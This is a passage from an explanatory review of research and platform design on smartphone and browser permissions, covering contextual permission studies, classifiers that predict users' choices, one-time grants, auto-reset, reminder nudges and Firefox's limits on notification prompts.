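At the end of the week, participants judged screenshots taken at random moments when apps used one of twelve sensitive permissions. Once they knew what the app had accessed, 30 of the 36 participants would have blocked at least one request. Altogether they would have blocked 149 of 423 requests, or 35%.

Participants' answers depended partly on whether the app was visible, meaning that it was on the screen or gave some other sign of running. They would have blocked 29% of requests from visible apps and 43% of those from hidden ones. They would have blocked about half of the requests made while the screen was off, but only 25 people answered those questions, and the difference from the other requests was not statistically significant.

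Visibility probably matters because it helps people see what the data is for. In just over half of the cases where participants wanted to block a request, they thought the app did not need the data for its task. One participant could not see why an alarm clock app needed their location. This fits the theory of contextual integrity, since a map app has a different role when it is giving directions than when it is running unseen.

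The study showed that people wanted different answers in different situations, but because they made these judgements after the fact, it did not show how often a stored first answer would be wrong.

### How often the first answer was wrong

In *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions*, Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2017) measured how consistently 131 people answered permission requests in early 2016. Once a day, each participant's phone asked whether they would have allowed a request that an app had just made. The phone could ask about the same app and permission several times, so the researchers treated the first answer as the stored one and compared it with the later ones. For the median participant, the first answer matched 85% of the later answers.

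That figure combines two groups. For the 53% of participants who allowed nearly everything or denied nearly everything, the first answer was right 93% of the time. For the other 47%, whose decisions varied more, it was right only 64% of the time. Ask on first use therefore worked best for people for whom a single setting for the whole phone would have worked almost as well.

One possible fix, asking once when the app is visible and once when it is hidden, did not improve accuracy when the researchers simulated it, and it raised the average number of prompts per person from about 12 to 16. People may have been using other cues besides visibility, or some may have answered the same question differently on different days, an inconsistency that no stored rule can fix.

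Ask on first use may do worse on ordinary phones than in the simulation. The researchers asked only about requests that revealed sensitive data, whereas Android 6.0 could show its prompt when an app just checked which location sources the phone had. Wijesekera and colleagues cite earlier work in which 79% of first requests revealed nothing sensitive. The owner may therefore answer while the app is doing something harmless, and the stored answer then applies when the app later reads their location.

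The study's main weakness is that answers had no consequences. Participants knew that a refusal would not affect the app, and they refused 60% of requests. The 85% figure may therefore not describe what people would do if refusing could mean losing a feature.

### A classifier that decides by context

The group therefore ran a test in which refusals took effect, reported in *Contextualizing Privacy Decisions for Better Prediction (and Protection)* (Wijesekera, Reardon and colleagues, 2018). For a week, 37 people used phones running a modified Android 6.0. The phones logged requests from 253 apps, of which 133 led to a prompt. Participants made 1,159 decisions and denied 24% of the requests, a far smaller share than when refusals had no effect.

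Ask on first use matched the median participant's later answers 80% of the time. Two thirds of its errors gave an app access that the person would have refused. Some of the mismatch may come from a misunderstanding, since 11 participants did not know that Android applies their answer to an ordinary prompt to later requests too. Someone who thinks they are giving a one-time grant is actually giving the app persistent access.

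The phones in the test used a classifier, a program that learns from earlier examples which requests a person would allow. It used four signals:

- the app making the request
- the app on the screen at that moment
- the permission
- whether the requesting app was visible

The system used these and the person's earlier answers to calculate two refusal rates. The first was how often the person had refused this permission to this app when the app was similarly visible or hidden. The second was how often they had refused the permission while the current app was on the screen, which could help with someone who is more guarded when, for example, a banking app is open. The 2017 version also tried using people's browsing, calling and screen-locking habits, but these added almost nothing to the information about the request itself.

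The classifier started with answers from the 131 people in the earlier study. Each new participant then answered 12 prompts, mostly about the kinds of request that their own apps made most often, and the classifier adjusted to their answers. After that, it allowed or denied requests itself and was meant to ask only when its confidence was low, which happened once each for four participants. Under ask on first use, the median participant would have seen 15 prompts.

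To test the classifier, the researchers kept sending prompts after the learning phase and compared each answer with the classifier's decision. "Preference" here means what someone tapped on a prompt. If people answer in haste or misunderstand a permission, a classifier trained on their answers learns to repeat the mistake, and the test scores the repeated mistake as correct.

The classifier that made decisions on people's phones matched 90% of answers, against 80% for ask on first use, which halves the errors from 20 to 10 in 100 accesses. The paper's headline result is a 95% match, which would cut the errors by 75%, to 5 in 100, but it comes from a second analysis that the researchers ran on a computer after the test.

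| Method | Participants | Median match | Errors in 100 accesses | F-score for refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask on first use | 37 | 80% | 20 | 0.45 |
| Classifier on the phones | 31 | 90% | 10 | 0.50 |
| Classifier in the later analysis | 37 | 95% | 5 | 0.51 |

Wijesekera and colleagues attributed the gap between the two classifiers to how the phone version handled its first training data. They expected a corrected version to close the gap, but did not test one on people's phones.

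The last column of the table is less encouraging. The F-score for refusals, which runs from 0 to 1, combines the share of predicted refusals that were real with the share of real refusals that the method caught. It barely rose, while the F-score for requests that people allowed rose from 0.73 to 0.89. Most of the improvement came from recognising requests that people were happy to allow, which saves them trouble but does less for privacy than a 75% cut in errors suggests. Participants allowed roughly 76% of all requests, so a phone that granted everything would have matched that share of their answers. That figure pools everyone's answers, so it isn't strictly comparable with the medians in the table.

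### Whether people expected the request

In 2022, Mendes, Brandão and colleagues reported a larger set of real decisions in *Effect of User Expectation on Mobile App Privacy*. They lent Android 9 phones to 93 people in Portugal for at least a week, between July 2020 and May 2021. Their permission manager prompted at every permission check, unless the person had answered the same question in the previous half hour. Each prompt also asked whether the person expected the request, given what they were doing with the phone.

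Apps made about 35 requests an hour on each phone. This is far below the 2015 count, partly because the two studies covered different permissions, but it is still too many for a person to answer. Participants answered 3% of them, or about 25 a day each. The rest timed out, were dismissed or were settled by reusing a recent answer.

On the Portuguese phones, people had not expected 46% of the 65,261 requests they answered. They allowed 92% of the expected requests and 38% of the unexpected ones. In the PrivaDroid study by Cao and colleagues, people allowed 73% of the requests that surprised them. The two studies covered different people and different prompts. PrivaDroid recorded Android's ordinary prompts, which generally appear while someone is using the app. The Portuguese phones also prompted for background requests that Android would have allowed without asking because of an earlier "yes".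 People may be least willing to allow these background requests.

The researchers found that in 15% of all decisions, participants refused something that Android 9 would have allowed based on an earlier answer. This figure leaves out cases where a stored refusal blocks something the person now wants. The 2017 study's error rate was also 15%, but it covered both kinds of error, so the agreement is partly a coincidence.

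The results on visibility conflict with the group's 2015 findings. The Portuguese participants allowed 68% of requests from visible apps and 62% of those from hidden ones, a much smaller gap than in 2015. Visibility did affect their expectations, since they expected about 60% of requests from visible apps and 34% of those from hidden ones. Mendes and colleagues found that the type of app and the permission mattered more than visibility to the decision. The results may differ because the 2015 participants looked at a screenshot and considered each case at leisure, while these participants answered dozens of prompts during an ordinary day. Neither sample represents phone owners in general. Most of the Portuguese participants were students, and 57% worked or studied in computing.

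Expectation also mattered more to some participants than to others. Most allowed what they expected and refused much of what they didn't, but some allowed or refused nearly everything regardless. A classifier that relied on expectation would need to learn which kind of user each person was. It would also have to guess what the user expected, because a phone can record which app is on the screen but not what its owner thinks that app is doing.

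### Would prediction work on ordinary phones?

The case for prediction is that people can't answer every request and that a stored first answer is often wrong, and both points are well supported. There is much less evidence that a classifier would do better in everyday use. The 90% result is based on 640 answers from 31 people over a few days. The researchers had given out 62 phones, and technical faults ruled out 14 of the 20 in the pilot. A week is also too short to show whether predictions stay accurate as people install new apps or change their minds.

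Refusing a request on the research phones was unusually painless because the system usually gave the app harmless substitute data to keep it working. An app that wanted the microphone, for example, received a recording of whale song. On a phone without this feature, refusals would break more apps, and people might allow more requests to avoid that. The 24% refusal rate, and a classifier trained on such answers, may not carry over to those phones.

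Even a small error rate would produce many wrong decisions, because apps on these phones made a sensitive request about every four seconds, or roughly 21,000 a day. If 5% of the decisions were wrong, each owner would have about a thousand wrong decisions a day. Many would be the same mistake repeated, but the owner would notice few of them. A wrong "yes" gives the app the data without changing anything on the screen, and a wrong "no" may make a feature fail for no apparent reason. When apps crashed during the test, most participants restarted them, and few thought of checking the permissions.

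The researchers tried to keep people in control with a permission manager that listed recent decisions and let people set rules that overrode the classifier. Fifteen of the 37 participants opened it during the week, and six made a setting stricter. Nearly everyone could use it when asked to in the final interview, so the difficulty was knowing that there was something to correct. Almost half of the participants also said that the prompts made them feel in control, and a good classifier removes those prompts. Even if the classifier correctly predicts that the owner would tap "Allow", its prediction isn't the owner's decision in the way that a tap is.

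Developers might also learn to ask at favourable moments, such as when their app is on the screen. In 2017, Wijesekera and colleagues tried the combinations of timing and visibility that an app could control and found no clear way to trick the classifier, though they did not claim to have covered every attack.

### What the platforms adopted instead

Research on predicting permission decisions continues. *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* (2025) compares language models' decisions about phone permissions with people's own, with and without information about the particular user, and *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) applies prediction to AI agents. But neither Google nor Apple appears to have adopted a classifier that answers permission requests for the owner. *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (2026) still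 describes Android's default consent screen as a list of the permissions an app wants. It also describes the iPhone's App Privacy Report, which logs each time an app uses a permission. An owner who reads the log can find an access they would have refused, but only after the app has the data.

Google did adopt the signal that the 2015 study stressed, and Mendes and colleagues connect that research with Android 10's while-in-use option for location. The option applies the same fixed rule to everyone, so it can't adapt to someone who wants an exception. It also does nothing about unwanted requests from visible apps, and the Portuguese participants refused about a third of all requests from visible apps. Its advantage over a classifier is that the owner chooses it and can tell in advance when the app will have access.

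## How do one-time grants and automatic expiry work?

While-in-use access limits when an app can use a permission, but the permission lasts until someone revokes it. One-time grants expire after a session, and auto-reset revokes permissions after months of disuse.

### What ends a one-time grant on a phone

When a messaging app requests the microphone on Android 11 or later, the dialog includes an "Only this time" button. According to Google's guide for programmers, *Request runtime permissions*, tapping it lets the app record while the app is on the screen. If the user switches to another app, the messaging app keeps its access for "a short period of time", which the guide does not define.

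An app can keep a one-time grant for much longer by running a foreground service, which is a task, such as giving directions, that continues off the screen while Android shows a notification about it. If the app is visible when it starts the service, access lasts until the service stops, so a one-time location grant can last for all of a four-hour drive.

Programmers have tested how long the short period lasts. CommonsWare's *Permission Permutations*, a chapter of a book on Android programming, describes an Android 11 test of an app with one-time access to location. The app kept access after the tester left and reopened it, and even after they swiped it off the list of recent apps and reopened it straight away. The prompt returned only after a longer wait. In CommonsWare's *Android R One-Time Permission Expiration Sometimes Kills Alarms, Jobs, More* (2020), an app in the background lost its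 permission in less than a minute.

An app can keep one-time access after the user swipes it away, which may surprise the many people who think of swiping as closing the app. *Understanding Android's One-Time Permissions and Their Privacy Implications* (2025), a blog post by a single tester, reports this with WhatsApp. The tester allowed the microphone for one call, swiped the app away and took another call within about a minute, and no prompt appeared. According to the post, Google's documentation promises that access ends as soon as an app closes. Google's guide to runtime permissions doesn't promise this, but the label on the one-time permission button suggests that the app will ask again for the next call.

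When the grant expires, Android also shuts down the app's running process, as it does after other revocations. CommonsWare initially reported that expiry could cancel an app's alarms and scheduled jobs. Its follow-up, *Android R One-Time Permission Problem Really an Android Studio Problem* (2020), traced that effect to Google's programming tool, so phone owners should not encounter it. The app has to request permission again the next time they use a feature that needs the microphone.

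On an iPhone, choosing "Allow Once" in the location dialog gives an app temporary while-in-use access. When the app is no longer in use, its status returns to "not determined", as it was before the first request, and the app may ask again. Apple's reference page does not specify how long that takes. *Adapting to the new 'allow just once' location permission in iOS 13*, by the software company Q42, reports that people can leave an app and come back without losing the grant, which iOS revokes only after a longer period of inactivity. An app that has only a person's approximate location can also request the precise location for a task such as turn-by-turn directions, and Apple reminds programmers that this authorization expires too.

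Both phone systems make it easier to allow access once than to refuse it once. Someone who wants to share their location only on some days can grant one-time access as often as they like, but one or two refusals permanently stop the prompts.

### Grants for a single visit to a website

Before version 116, Chrome users could allow a site permanently, block it permanently, or click the "x" to refuse for the time being, but they could not allow it temporarily. According to Google's *One-time permissions in Chrome*, version 116 added "Allow this time" on desktop computers for location, the camera and the microphone. Google tested the same option in Chrome for Android the following year, as Android Central's *Chrome for Android will soon accept one-time permissions on websites* reported.

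Safari and Firefox already had temporary grants and made them the default. *Websites Need Your Permission Too* (Harbach, 2024) explains why short grants may suit websites better than apps. People choose an app in a store and install it, which suggests that they trust it and plan to keep it, but they visit many websites only briefly. *One-time permissions are here to stay!* (Bruaroey, 2025) warns that a page with a lasting camera grant can turn on the camera without a click, so a forgotten tab could start recording at any time.

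The table compares the phone rules with those of desktop browsers. The location rules for Safari and Firefox come from Google's description of Safari 16 and Firefox 115, so newer versions may differ.

| System | Resources | How a person gets a one-time grant | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android 11 and later | Location, camera, microphone | Taps "Only this time" | A short time in the background, or the end of a foreground service |
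| iOS 13 and later | Location | Taps "Allow Once" | A period without using the app |
| Chrome | Location, camera, microphone | Clicks "Allow this time" | Leaving or closing the page, five minutes in the background, or 16 hours in total |
| Safari | Location, camera, microphone | By default | For location, moving to another page, or 24 hours if the person ticks a box; for the camera and microphone, closing the page |
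| Firefox | Location, camera, microphone | By default, unless the person ticks a box to make the grant persistent | Closing the page |

Chrome's rules are the most detailed, and they vary by resource. When someone switches to another tab, Chrome immediately stops the first page from reading their location. If they return within five minutes, the page can resume without a prompt, and the five-minute timer resets. With the camera or microphone, the page can keep recording in the background while Chrome shows a red dot on the tab, and the timer starts only when recording stops. The 16-hour limit keeps running in both cases, so "Allow this time" could let a background tab record for up to 16 hours if the person doesn't notice the dot.

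Chrome shows a website the status "granted" whether the grant is temporary or permanent. In a discussion among web standards writers, Jacky (2023) explained that this is because a site that could tell the difference might refuse to work until the visitor gave it permanent access. iPhone apps likewise receive the same status after "Allow Once" as after "Allow While Using App", according to Q42.

Hiding the difference makes things harder for honest developers. In *CLLocationManager (iOS/macOS) callback change request*, a post on Apple's developer site, a developer complains that if the owner has tapped "Allow Once", an app's later request for background location fails without a message. The app can't tell that the first answer caused the failure, so it can't explain to the owner what to change.

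### Automatic removal from unused apps and sites

One-time grants help only people who choose them. Android's auto-reset deals with persistent grants that users have probably forgotten. If nobody uses an app for a few months, Android removes its runtime permissions, as if the user had set each one to "Deny" in the settings. According to Android Central, the user then gets a message and can restore the permissions when they next use the app. Android Central reports that the reset happens after 39 days without use, which does not match Google's "a few months".

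Google decided that adding prompts to review old permissions was not the best strategy. That is consistent with interviews by Shen and colleagues, which found that few people checked their permissions regularly. A system that relied on these checks would leave most old grants in place.

Some apps do useful work without anyone opening them, such as one that shares a child's location with a parent. Visontay and Jiang (2021), in *Making permissions auto-reset available to billions more devices*, explain that such an app can ask the user to turn auto-reset off. Android also exempts some apps and permissions automatically, including permissions fixed by an employer's policy and active apps that administer company devices. The opt-out was awkward to use at first. CommonsWare's *Automatic Permission Removal* found that Android 11 sent users to the app's main settings page instead of the screen with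 the switch.

In December 2021, Google started extending Android 11's auto-reset feature to phones running Android 6.0 to 10, and it planned to reach all of them in the first quarter of 2022. It used Google Play services, which lets it add features to older phones. Android 12 added hibernation, which also clears unused apps' temporary files and stops those apps from running in the background.

The extension brought auto-reset to many more phones, but by default it still applied only to apps that targeted Android 11 or later. Owners could turn it on themselves for apps that targeted Android 6.0 to 10, but not for apps built for older versions, which still received everything on the install-time list. An app that its developer abandoned in 2018 therefore kept its permissions unless the owner intervened, even though owners were likely to have forgotten such an app.

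Android's automatic expiry also depends on how long the whole app has gone unused, so an app that is opened regularly can keep a permission it hasn't used for years. For example, someone might let a shopping app use the microphone to try voice search, then never search by voice again. If they still open the app every week, it keeps the microphone permission. While-in-use and one-time grants protect better in this case because they limit access even when the person keeps using the app.

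Chrome similarly removes permissions from websites a person has not used recently, according to Google's *Change site settings permissions*, which does not give a number of days. Chrome also revokes some sites' permission to send notifications, under separate rules. Safari keeps any decision about location for a day at most, so it hardly needs such a rule there.

### How often do people choose the one-time option?

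There is very little published evidence on how people use one-time grants. Apple and Google have offered them for years and could count how often people choose them, but neither appears to have published the figure. Google reports that people in its user research were often not ready to make a lasting decision about a website. It expected "Allow this time" to make them more willing to try a feature and perhaps less willing to grant permanent access. That prediction is reasonable, but Google's page includes no results that test it.

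Participants in the PrivaDroid study by Cao and colleagues said they would have preferred a temporary grant for about a quarter of the permissions they granted. But if offered a one-time button, they might still choose the persistent grant to avoid being asked again.

In *Approximate vs Precise*, Berke and Johnson (2026) showed 2,579 American Android users location dialogs that included "Only this time". Of these users, 43% refused location access to a wallpaper app, 17% to a local news app and 2% to a ride-sharing app. In their main analysis, Berke and Johnson count both one-time and while-in-use grants as allowing access. Every participant had the one-time option, so the experiment can't show whether people who chose it would otherwise have refused or given a longer grant. The apps were imaginary, and participants didn't have to answer the same prompt again the next day.

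Field data has not settled the question either. Prange and colleagues could not fully separate expired one-time grants from permissions that owners had removed themselves. After Apple released iOS 13, a location-data firm found that apps were receiving 24% less location data while open, according to MacRumors' *New Figures Suggest Apple's Location Privacy Controls in iOS 13 Are Working* (2020). Choosing "Allow Once" every time would not reduce the data an open app receives, so at least some of the fall must have another cause. The same update introduced periodic notices about background tracking, which may have led people to change their settings. The firm's sample was also limited, since its figures on background location came from a single British app publisher, according to MarTech's *There's been a nearly 70% decline in always-on location data*.

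There is better evidence that people use temporary *refusals*. Harbach analysed 28 days of data from more than 100 million desktop installations of Chrome, collected before Chrome added the one-time option. Across location prompts, combining those that followed a click or other interaction with those that did not, people ignored or dismissed about 82%, allowed 11% and permanently blocked 7%. Ignoring a prompt may not be a decision, but people actively dismissed about 31% of the prompts. Many apparently wanted to get rid of the prompt without deciding for good. It is unknown whether they are as keen to put off granting lasting access.

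No study seems to have followed people who repeatedly choose one-time grants, so it is also unknown whether the prompts annoy them into granting permanent access. The phone dialogs make that easy, because the longer grant is one tap away each time and people who need the feature can stop the prompts only by choosing it. Some websites have added to the pressure. According to Bruaroey, video-meeting sites designed around persistent access sent people who hadn't granted it through an introductory page at every meeting, as if they were new users.

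### Prompts and exposure over a month

A one-time grant should give an app less access but lead to more prompts. The reduction in access depends on what the person would have chosen instead and how often they need the feature.

Suppose someone uses a bus app for five minutes before work and five minutes after, on 22 days of a 30-day month. That makes 44 sessions and 220 minutes with the app on the screen. In the first case, they need their location in every session. In the second, they need it only four times, to find an unfamiliar stop, and the app requests it only when they tap "Stops near me". Exposure here means the time when the app *could* read their location.

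| Grant | Prompts, location needed every time | Exposure | Prompts, location needed four times | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-time | 44 | 3 hours 40 minutes | 4 | At most 20 minutes |
| Persistent, while in use | 1 | 3 hours 40 minutes | 1 | Up to 3 hours 40 minutes |
| Persistent, at all times | 1, plus a visit to the settings on Android 11 or later | Up to 720 hours | 1, plus a visit to the settings | Up to 720 hours |

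The table excludes the short time a one-time grant lasts after the app leaves the screen. At one minute per session, that would add at most 44 minutes in the first case and four in the second.

For the daily user, a one-time grant has no advantage over while-in-use access. They answer 43 more prompts, and the app can read their location for just as long. The extra prompts may also add to habituation. Most of the reduction in exposure comes from refusing background access, which takes one decision. In the second case, the one-time grant is worthwhile because three extra prompts cut the exposure by about nine tenths.

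That result depends on the developer. If the app requests location every time it opens, the occasional user also faces 44 prompts. They can't refuse 40 and allow four, because the prompts soon stop after refusals. Google advises developers to wait to ask until the user uses the feature that needs the permission, and one-time grants work well only if developers follow that advice.

Exposure time is also a poor measure of what the app learns. A single reading at the stop nearest someone's home can reveal roughly where they live, and the app can send it to a server within seconds. When the grant expires, Android or iOS blocks further readings but can't delete that copy. Berke and Johnson cite reports that data brokers have offered location data from phone apps for sale. If an app sells its data, a one-time grant may limit how much it learns about a person's movements, but the data it does collect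 can still be passed on long after the grant expires.

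## Do reminders change what people allow?

Auto-reset doesn't affect an app that someone opens every week, and few people check their permissions unprompted. Apple and Google therefore send reminders for some persistent grants, telling people what access they have allowed and offering to change it. In the most detailed experiment, reminders led most participants to restrict some access, but the experiment had only 23 participants and the reminders ran for eight days. Neither company appears to have published figures on the effect of its own reminders.

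### How the location reminders work

From iOS 8, iPhones occasionally asked people whether an app should keep its access to their location in the background. iOS 13 added a record of what the app had done. Screenshots of a test version, published by 9to5Mac in June 2019, showed a map of the places where an app had read the phone's location. In Trusted Reviews' *iOS 13 has new location tracking warnings and it might shock you* (2019), the notice read "Tesla has been using your location in the background", followed by a question about whether to keep allowing this and Tesla's own explanation.

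In the released version, the notice also shows how many times the app has used the location in the background and over how many days, according to How-To Geek's *Why Your iPhone Keeps Asking You About Background Location Use*. The owner can keep allowing this access or tap "Change to Only While Using". Apple's *iPhone User Guide* confirms that the map shows places where the app recently accessed the location, and explains how to hide the map.

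People who choose "Always Allow" still get reminders. iDownloadBlog reported that they came back every few days and that Apple described this as intentional. Zendrive's *iOS 13*, a guide from a company whose software depends on background location, says that people who grant background access get occasional reminders, but those who tap "Keep Only While Using" get no more requests for it.

In May 2019, Google announced that Android 10 would remind users when an app had read their location in the background. The reminder is a notification that names the app and opens its settings when tapped (Android Police, 2019). According to the Android Open Source Project's *Background location access reminder*, an app triggers the reminder by reading the phone's precise location in the background, but not by reading only the approximate location. Android shows at most one reminder a day, so if three apps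 trigger one, the notifications take 72 hours to appear.

Android also exempts apps with "Allow all the time" access from reminders after they first use the location in the background, so each app seems to get only one reminder, however long it keeps tracking. This makes Android's reminders much less annoying than Apple's, but an owner who swipes one away may never see another about that app.

### An experiment with 23 people

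Almuhimedi, Schaub and colleagues (2015) tested reminders on people's own Android phones between May and July 2014 in *Your Location has been Shared 5,398 Times!* Android still used install-time lists then, but versions 4.3 to 4.4.1 contained a hidden permission manager, AppOps, where users could switch off individual permissions. For the first week, the researchers only recorded what participants' apps accessed. They then gave participants a way to open AppOps and told them about it by email and text message. After another week, they began sending one full-screen reminder, or "nudge", a day at a random time between 11am and 8pm.

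Each nudge covered one type of data, which was location, contacts, the calendar or the call log. It showed how many apps had accessed that data and how many times in total, and it named three of the apps. The highlighted button was "Let me change my settings". Another button led to a count for each app, and the third was "Keep sharing my location", with the wording changed to match the type of data.

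| Result | Week with AppOps alone | Eight days with AppOps and nudges |
|---|---|---|
| People who reviewed their permissions | 22 of 23 | 22 of 23 |
| People who restricted any | 15 of 23 | 16 of 23 |
| Permissions restricted | 272 | 122 |

The nudges came after people had already dealt with the permissions that bothered them most, so the totals make the nudges look less useful than they were. Participants were also losing interest in AppOps. The share who opened it fell from 39% on the tenth day of the study to under 10% within a few days. Still, 21 people opened AppOps in response to at least one nudge, and 14 restricted a permission within ten minutes of doing so. These responses account for 95 of the 122 restrictions. Five people who had restricted nothing in the previous week restricted at least one permission once they received nudges. The paper's abstract gives the share who restricted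 permissions as 58%, although 14 out of 23 is 61%.

Only 17 of the 125 nudges that participants received led directly to a restriction. Participants opened the settings after 53 nudges, chose to keep sharing after 31 and ignored 41. Carnegie Mellon's announcement of the study, *Study Shows People Act To Protect Privacy* (Spice, 2015), claimed that people who learn the exact number of accesses "rapidly act to limit further sharing". Most participants did act, but usually only once.

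Some participants left their settings unchanged because the nudge came at a bad time. One woman tapped "Keep sharing" because she was at work, and said she would otherwise have changed the setting. Another participant was out running when a nudge covered the running app, and dismissed the nudge in confusion. It would be a mistake for a platform to count these taps as consent.

The study can't separate the effect of the numbers from the effect of the interruption, because it had no comparison group that kept AppOps without nudges, and none that received a plain message to check its settings. There is evidence for both effects. People opened the settings more often when the counts were higher, and all eight participants who gave interviews said the numbers had caught their attention. One of them, shocked by a count of 4,182, blocked a weather app's access and then deleted the app. But 68% of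 the permissions people restricted after a nudge were for a different kind of data from the one the nudge mentioned. AppOps listed everything an app could reach on one screen, so part of the benefit probably came from getting people to open it.

### Judging a record instead of a forecast

When people answer a first prompt, they have to predict how the app will use its access. A reminder shows them what the app did, so they can correct a stored answer that turned out to be wrong.

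But the record is hard to interpret. Quartz's *What to do when an iPhone app is using your location* describes a notice that Facebook had used the location 34 times in three days, and points out that people may struggle to decide whether that is impressive or creepy. A high count doesn't necessarily indicate harm. A running app may take thousands of readings along a route the runner asked it to record, while a single reading can reveal where someone lives. Apple's map is more informative than the count because it shows what the app could have learned. Neither the map nor the count shows whether the company kept or sold the data.

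Apple's notice about screen recording on Macs, introduced in 2024 with macOS 15 (Sequoia), recurs like a reminder but is worded like a first prompt. According to MacRumors' *macOS Sequoia Will Require Users to Update Screen Recording App Permissions Monthly* (2024), the notice warns that the app is requesting to "bypass the system private window picker" and could record personal information. The picker is a system menu where people choose what an app may capture each time. Apps that use older methods can capture the whole screen without it.

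The notice describes what the app *could* record, so the same text would cover a tool that copied the colour of one pixel and a program that recorded an hour-long meeting. Someone who has already granted the permission therefore gets no new evidence from the notice and has no reason to change their answer.

### How often is too often?

The Mac notice was unpopular before it was released. In the first test versions that had it, each app needed approval every week and again after every restart. heise online's *macOS 15* noted that Apple had once run an advertisement mocking Windows Vista for its security prompts. In *macOS Sequoia adds weekly permission prompt for screenshot and screen recording apps*, a post on Apple's developer forum, someone with six trusted apps asked for an "always allow" option. Weekly approvals for six apps would have meant 312 prompts a year, not counting those after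 restarts.

In August 2024, Apple made the notice monthly and stopped prompting people after restarts, changes that 9to5Mac attributed to the complaints. The person with six apps would then see 72 notices a year. The button now read "Allow For One Month", and there was no permanent option. TidBITS's *Apple Reduces Excessive Sequoia Permission Requests, Shifts to Monthly* (2024) still considered the repeated prompts unnecessary, and listed Photoshop, Slack and Zoom among the apps with legitimate reasons to request the permission. Within days of the public release in September, people could download Amnesia, an app that edits a settings file to silence the notices, according to MacRumors' *Amnesia App Offers Easy Way to Get Rid of Monthly Access Reminders* (2024).

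Apple next made the frequency of reminders depend on use. According to the *macOS Sequoia 15.1 Release Notes*, people who regularly use an app whose risks they have already accepted will see fewer dialogs. This is sensible because it saves reminders for apps that people may have forgotten, but a familiar app can still record more than its user realises.

The same release let employers and other owners of managed Macs turn the notices off. Pixel Envy's *Screen Recording Alert Changes in MacOS 15.1 Beta* quotes Benjamin Brooks, who observed that companies install software that takes screenshots of what their staff do. An employee who never chose such software has more use for a reminder than someone who installed a screenshot tool last week, but the employer can now turn it off.

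These complaints show that the notices annoyed people, but they don't establish habituation, because an annoyed person may still read every notice. The experiment by Almuhimedi and colleagues comes closer to measuring a fall in attention, because participants could receive a second nudge about the same data four days after the first. They opened the settings after 23 of 41 first nudges but only 11 of 41 second ones.

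Habituation may explain that drop, but the researchers thought it more likely that people's preferences hadn't changed in four days. A second nudge also usually showed much smaller numbers than a first, because it counted accesses over only the previous four days instead of 14 to 18. Smaller numbers prompted fewer people to open the settings. Almuhimedi and colleagues left open whether nudges would keep working over a longer period, and suggested that nudges omit apps the person had already approved.

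Apple has since taken a different approach on the Mac. Help Net Security's *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents* (November 2026) reported that a test version of macOS 27.3 shows an indicator in the menu bar whenever one app controls another through a new system permission. The indicator doesn't interrupt people or need an answer, but testers found no way to dismiss it, and one called it "super annoying", especially for apps that already had permission.

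### Did background tracking fall after iOS 13?

The size of the iPhone reminder's effect is unknown. MarTech reported that always-on location data fell by nearly 70%, but the figure comes from a location-data firm with a narrow sample. Such firms sell services to advertisers who use this data, so they have a commercial interest in how the industry sees Apple's changes. The figure may be right, but nobody independent seems to have checked it.

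Even an accurate figure would not isolate the effect of the reminders, because iOS 13 also stopped apps from offering "Always Allow" in their first location prompt. According to MacRumors' *Apple Responds to Report on iOS 13's Frequent Location Tracking Reminders* (2019), people who wanted to grant continuous access immediately had to find the option in the settings. Fewer people would therefore have granted background access even without reminders. Separating the two effects would require comparing similar people who did and didn't receive reminders. Apple could easily do this and may have done so privately.

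### Do the notices favour the platforms' own apps?

Developers have complained that the reminders put their apps at a disadvantage against Apple's and Google's. If two apps share a family's location and only one triggers warnings, the other will look safer even if it collects the same data.

On Android, the complaint has some basis in Google's published rules. Apps that receive their permissions by default don't trigger the reminder, and according to Google's page, this covers most preinstalled apps. The exemption also helps phone manufacturers and carriers, whose apps come preinstalled. Participants in the AppOps study were especially keen to restrict preinstalled apps they never used, and one blocked a whole set from his carrier, though there is a case for not warning people about a system service that they can't sensibly switch off.

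The evidence on iPhones is weaker. 9to5Mac's screenshots from the test version include a notice about the Apple Store app, so Apple did not exempt everything it makes. But a shopping app is a poor test because the complaint matters most for location services built into iOS that compete with other companies' apps.

Developers have a stronger argument about the repetition, which affects any app that depends on background location. The iPhone keeps prompting people to confirm access they have already allowed, but it doesn't prompt them again after they refuse. Suppose people who want an app to track them tap the wrong button on 5% of reminders. After 20 reminders, about 64% would have turned off the access by mistake at least once. They could restore it in the settings, but some would notice only that the app had stopped working properly. Apple can reasonably reply that the opposite mistake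 is worse, because someone who leaves tracking on by accident may never notice.

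## What did browsers do about unwanted notification prompts?

Browser makers limited which websites could show notification prompts, and when. This relied less on people's attention than reminders, which work only if people read them and reconsider. Firefox began requiring a click or key press before a site could show the prompt, and Chrome began hiding prompts from people who were unlikely to accept them. Both measures reduced interruptions but also hid some prompts from people who wanted notifications.

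### Why sites prompted people on arrival

A website notification appears on a phone or computer like a message from an installed app, even when the site isn't open. It might announce a meeting on a calendar site or a sale at a shop. Before a site can send notifications, it must call a browser function that shows a permission prompt. Harbach notes that sites have generally been free to show prompts at any time, even while the page is still loading.

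Sites could prompt every visitor with very little code, and doing so could be worthwhile even if nearly everyone refused. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, reported in November 2019 that the browser had shown 1.45 billion notification prompts in a single month and that people had accepted 23.66 million of them, or 1.6%. At that rate, a news site that prompted a million visitors could send headlines to about 16,000 of them. After someone clicked "Not Now", Firefox's refusal button, a site could prompt them again each time they opened it in a new tab.

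People saw a stream of notification prompts from sites they had just reached through a search and might never visit again. Mozilla's *Reducing Notification Permission Prompt Spam in Firefox* (2019) reported that users of Firefox's beta version saw about 18 million notification prompts in a month and accepted fewer than 3%. They accepted about 85% of prompts for the camera or microphone, probably because those tend to appear when someone is starting a call and knows why the site needs access.

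Mozilla also found that people left the site immediately after almost 19% of notification prompts. Some would have left anyway, and Mozilla had no comparison group that saw no prompts, so it is unclear how many left because of the prompt. Site owners could easily count new subscribers, but visitors lost to the prompt were much harder to identify.

### Firefox's click requirement

In April 2019, as an experiment, Mozilla made Nightly, an early test version of Firefox, refuse notification requests unless they followed a click or key press. For the first two weeks it refused them silently, and for the last two it showed an animated icon in the address bar, which people could click to see the prompt. A separate study of 0.1% of people using the ordinary version recorded how they answered prompts, without restricting when the prompts appeared.

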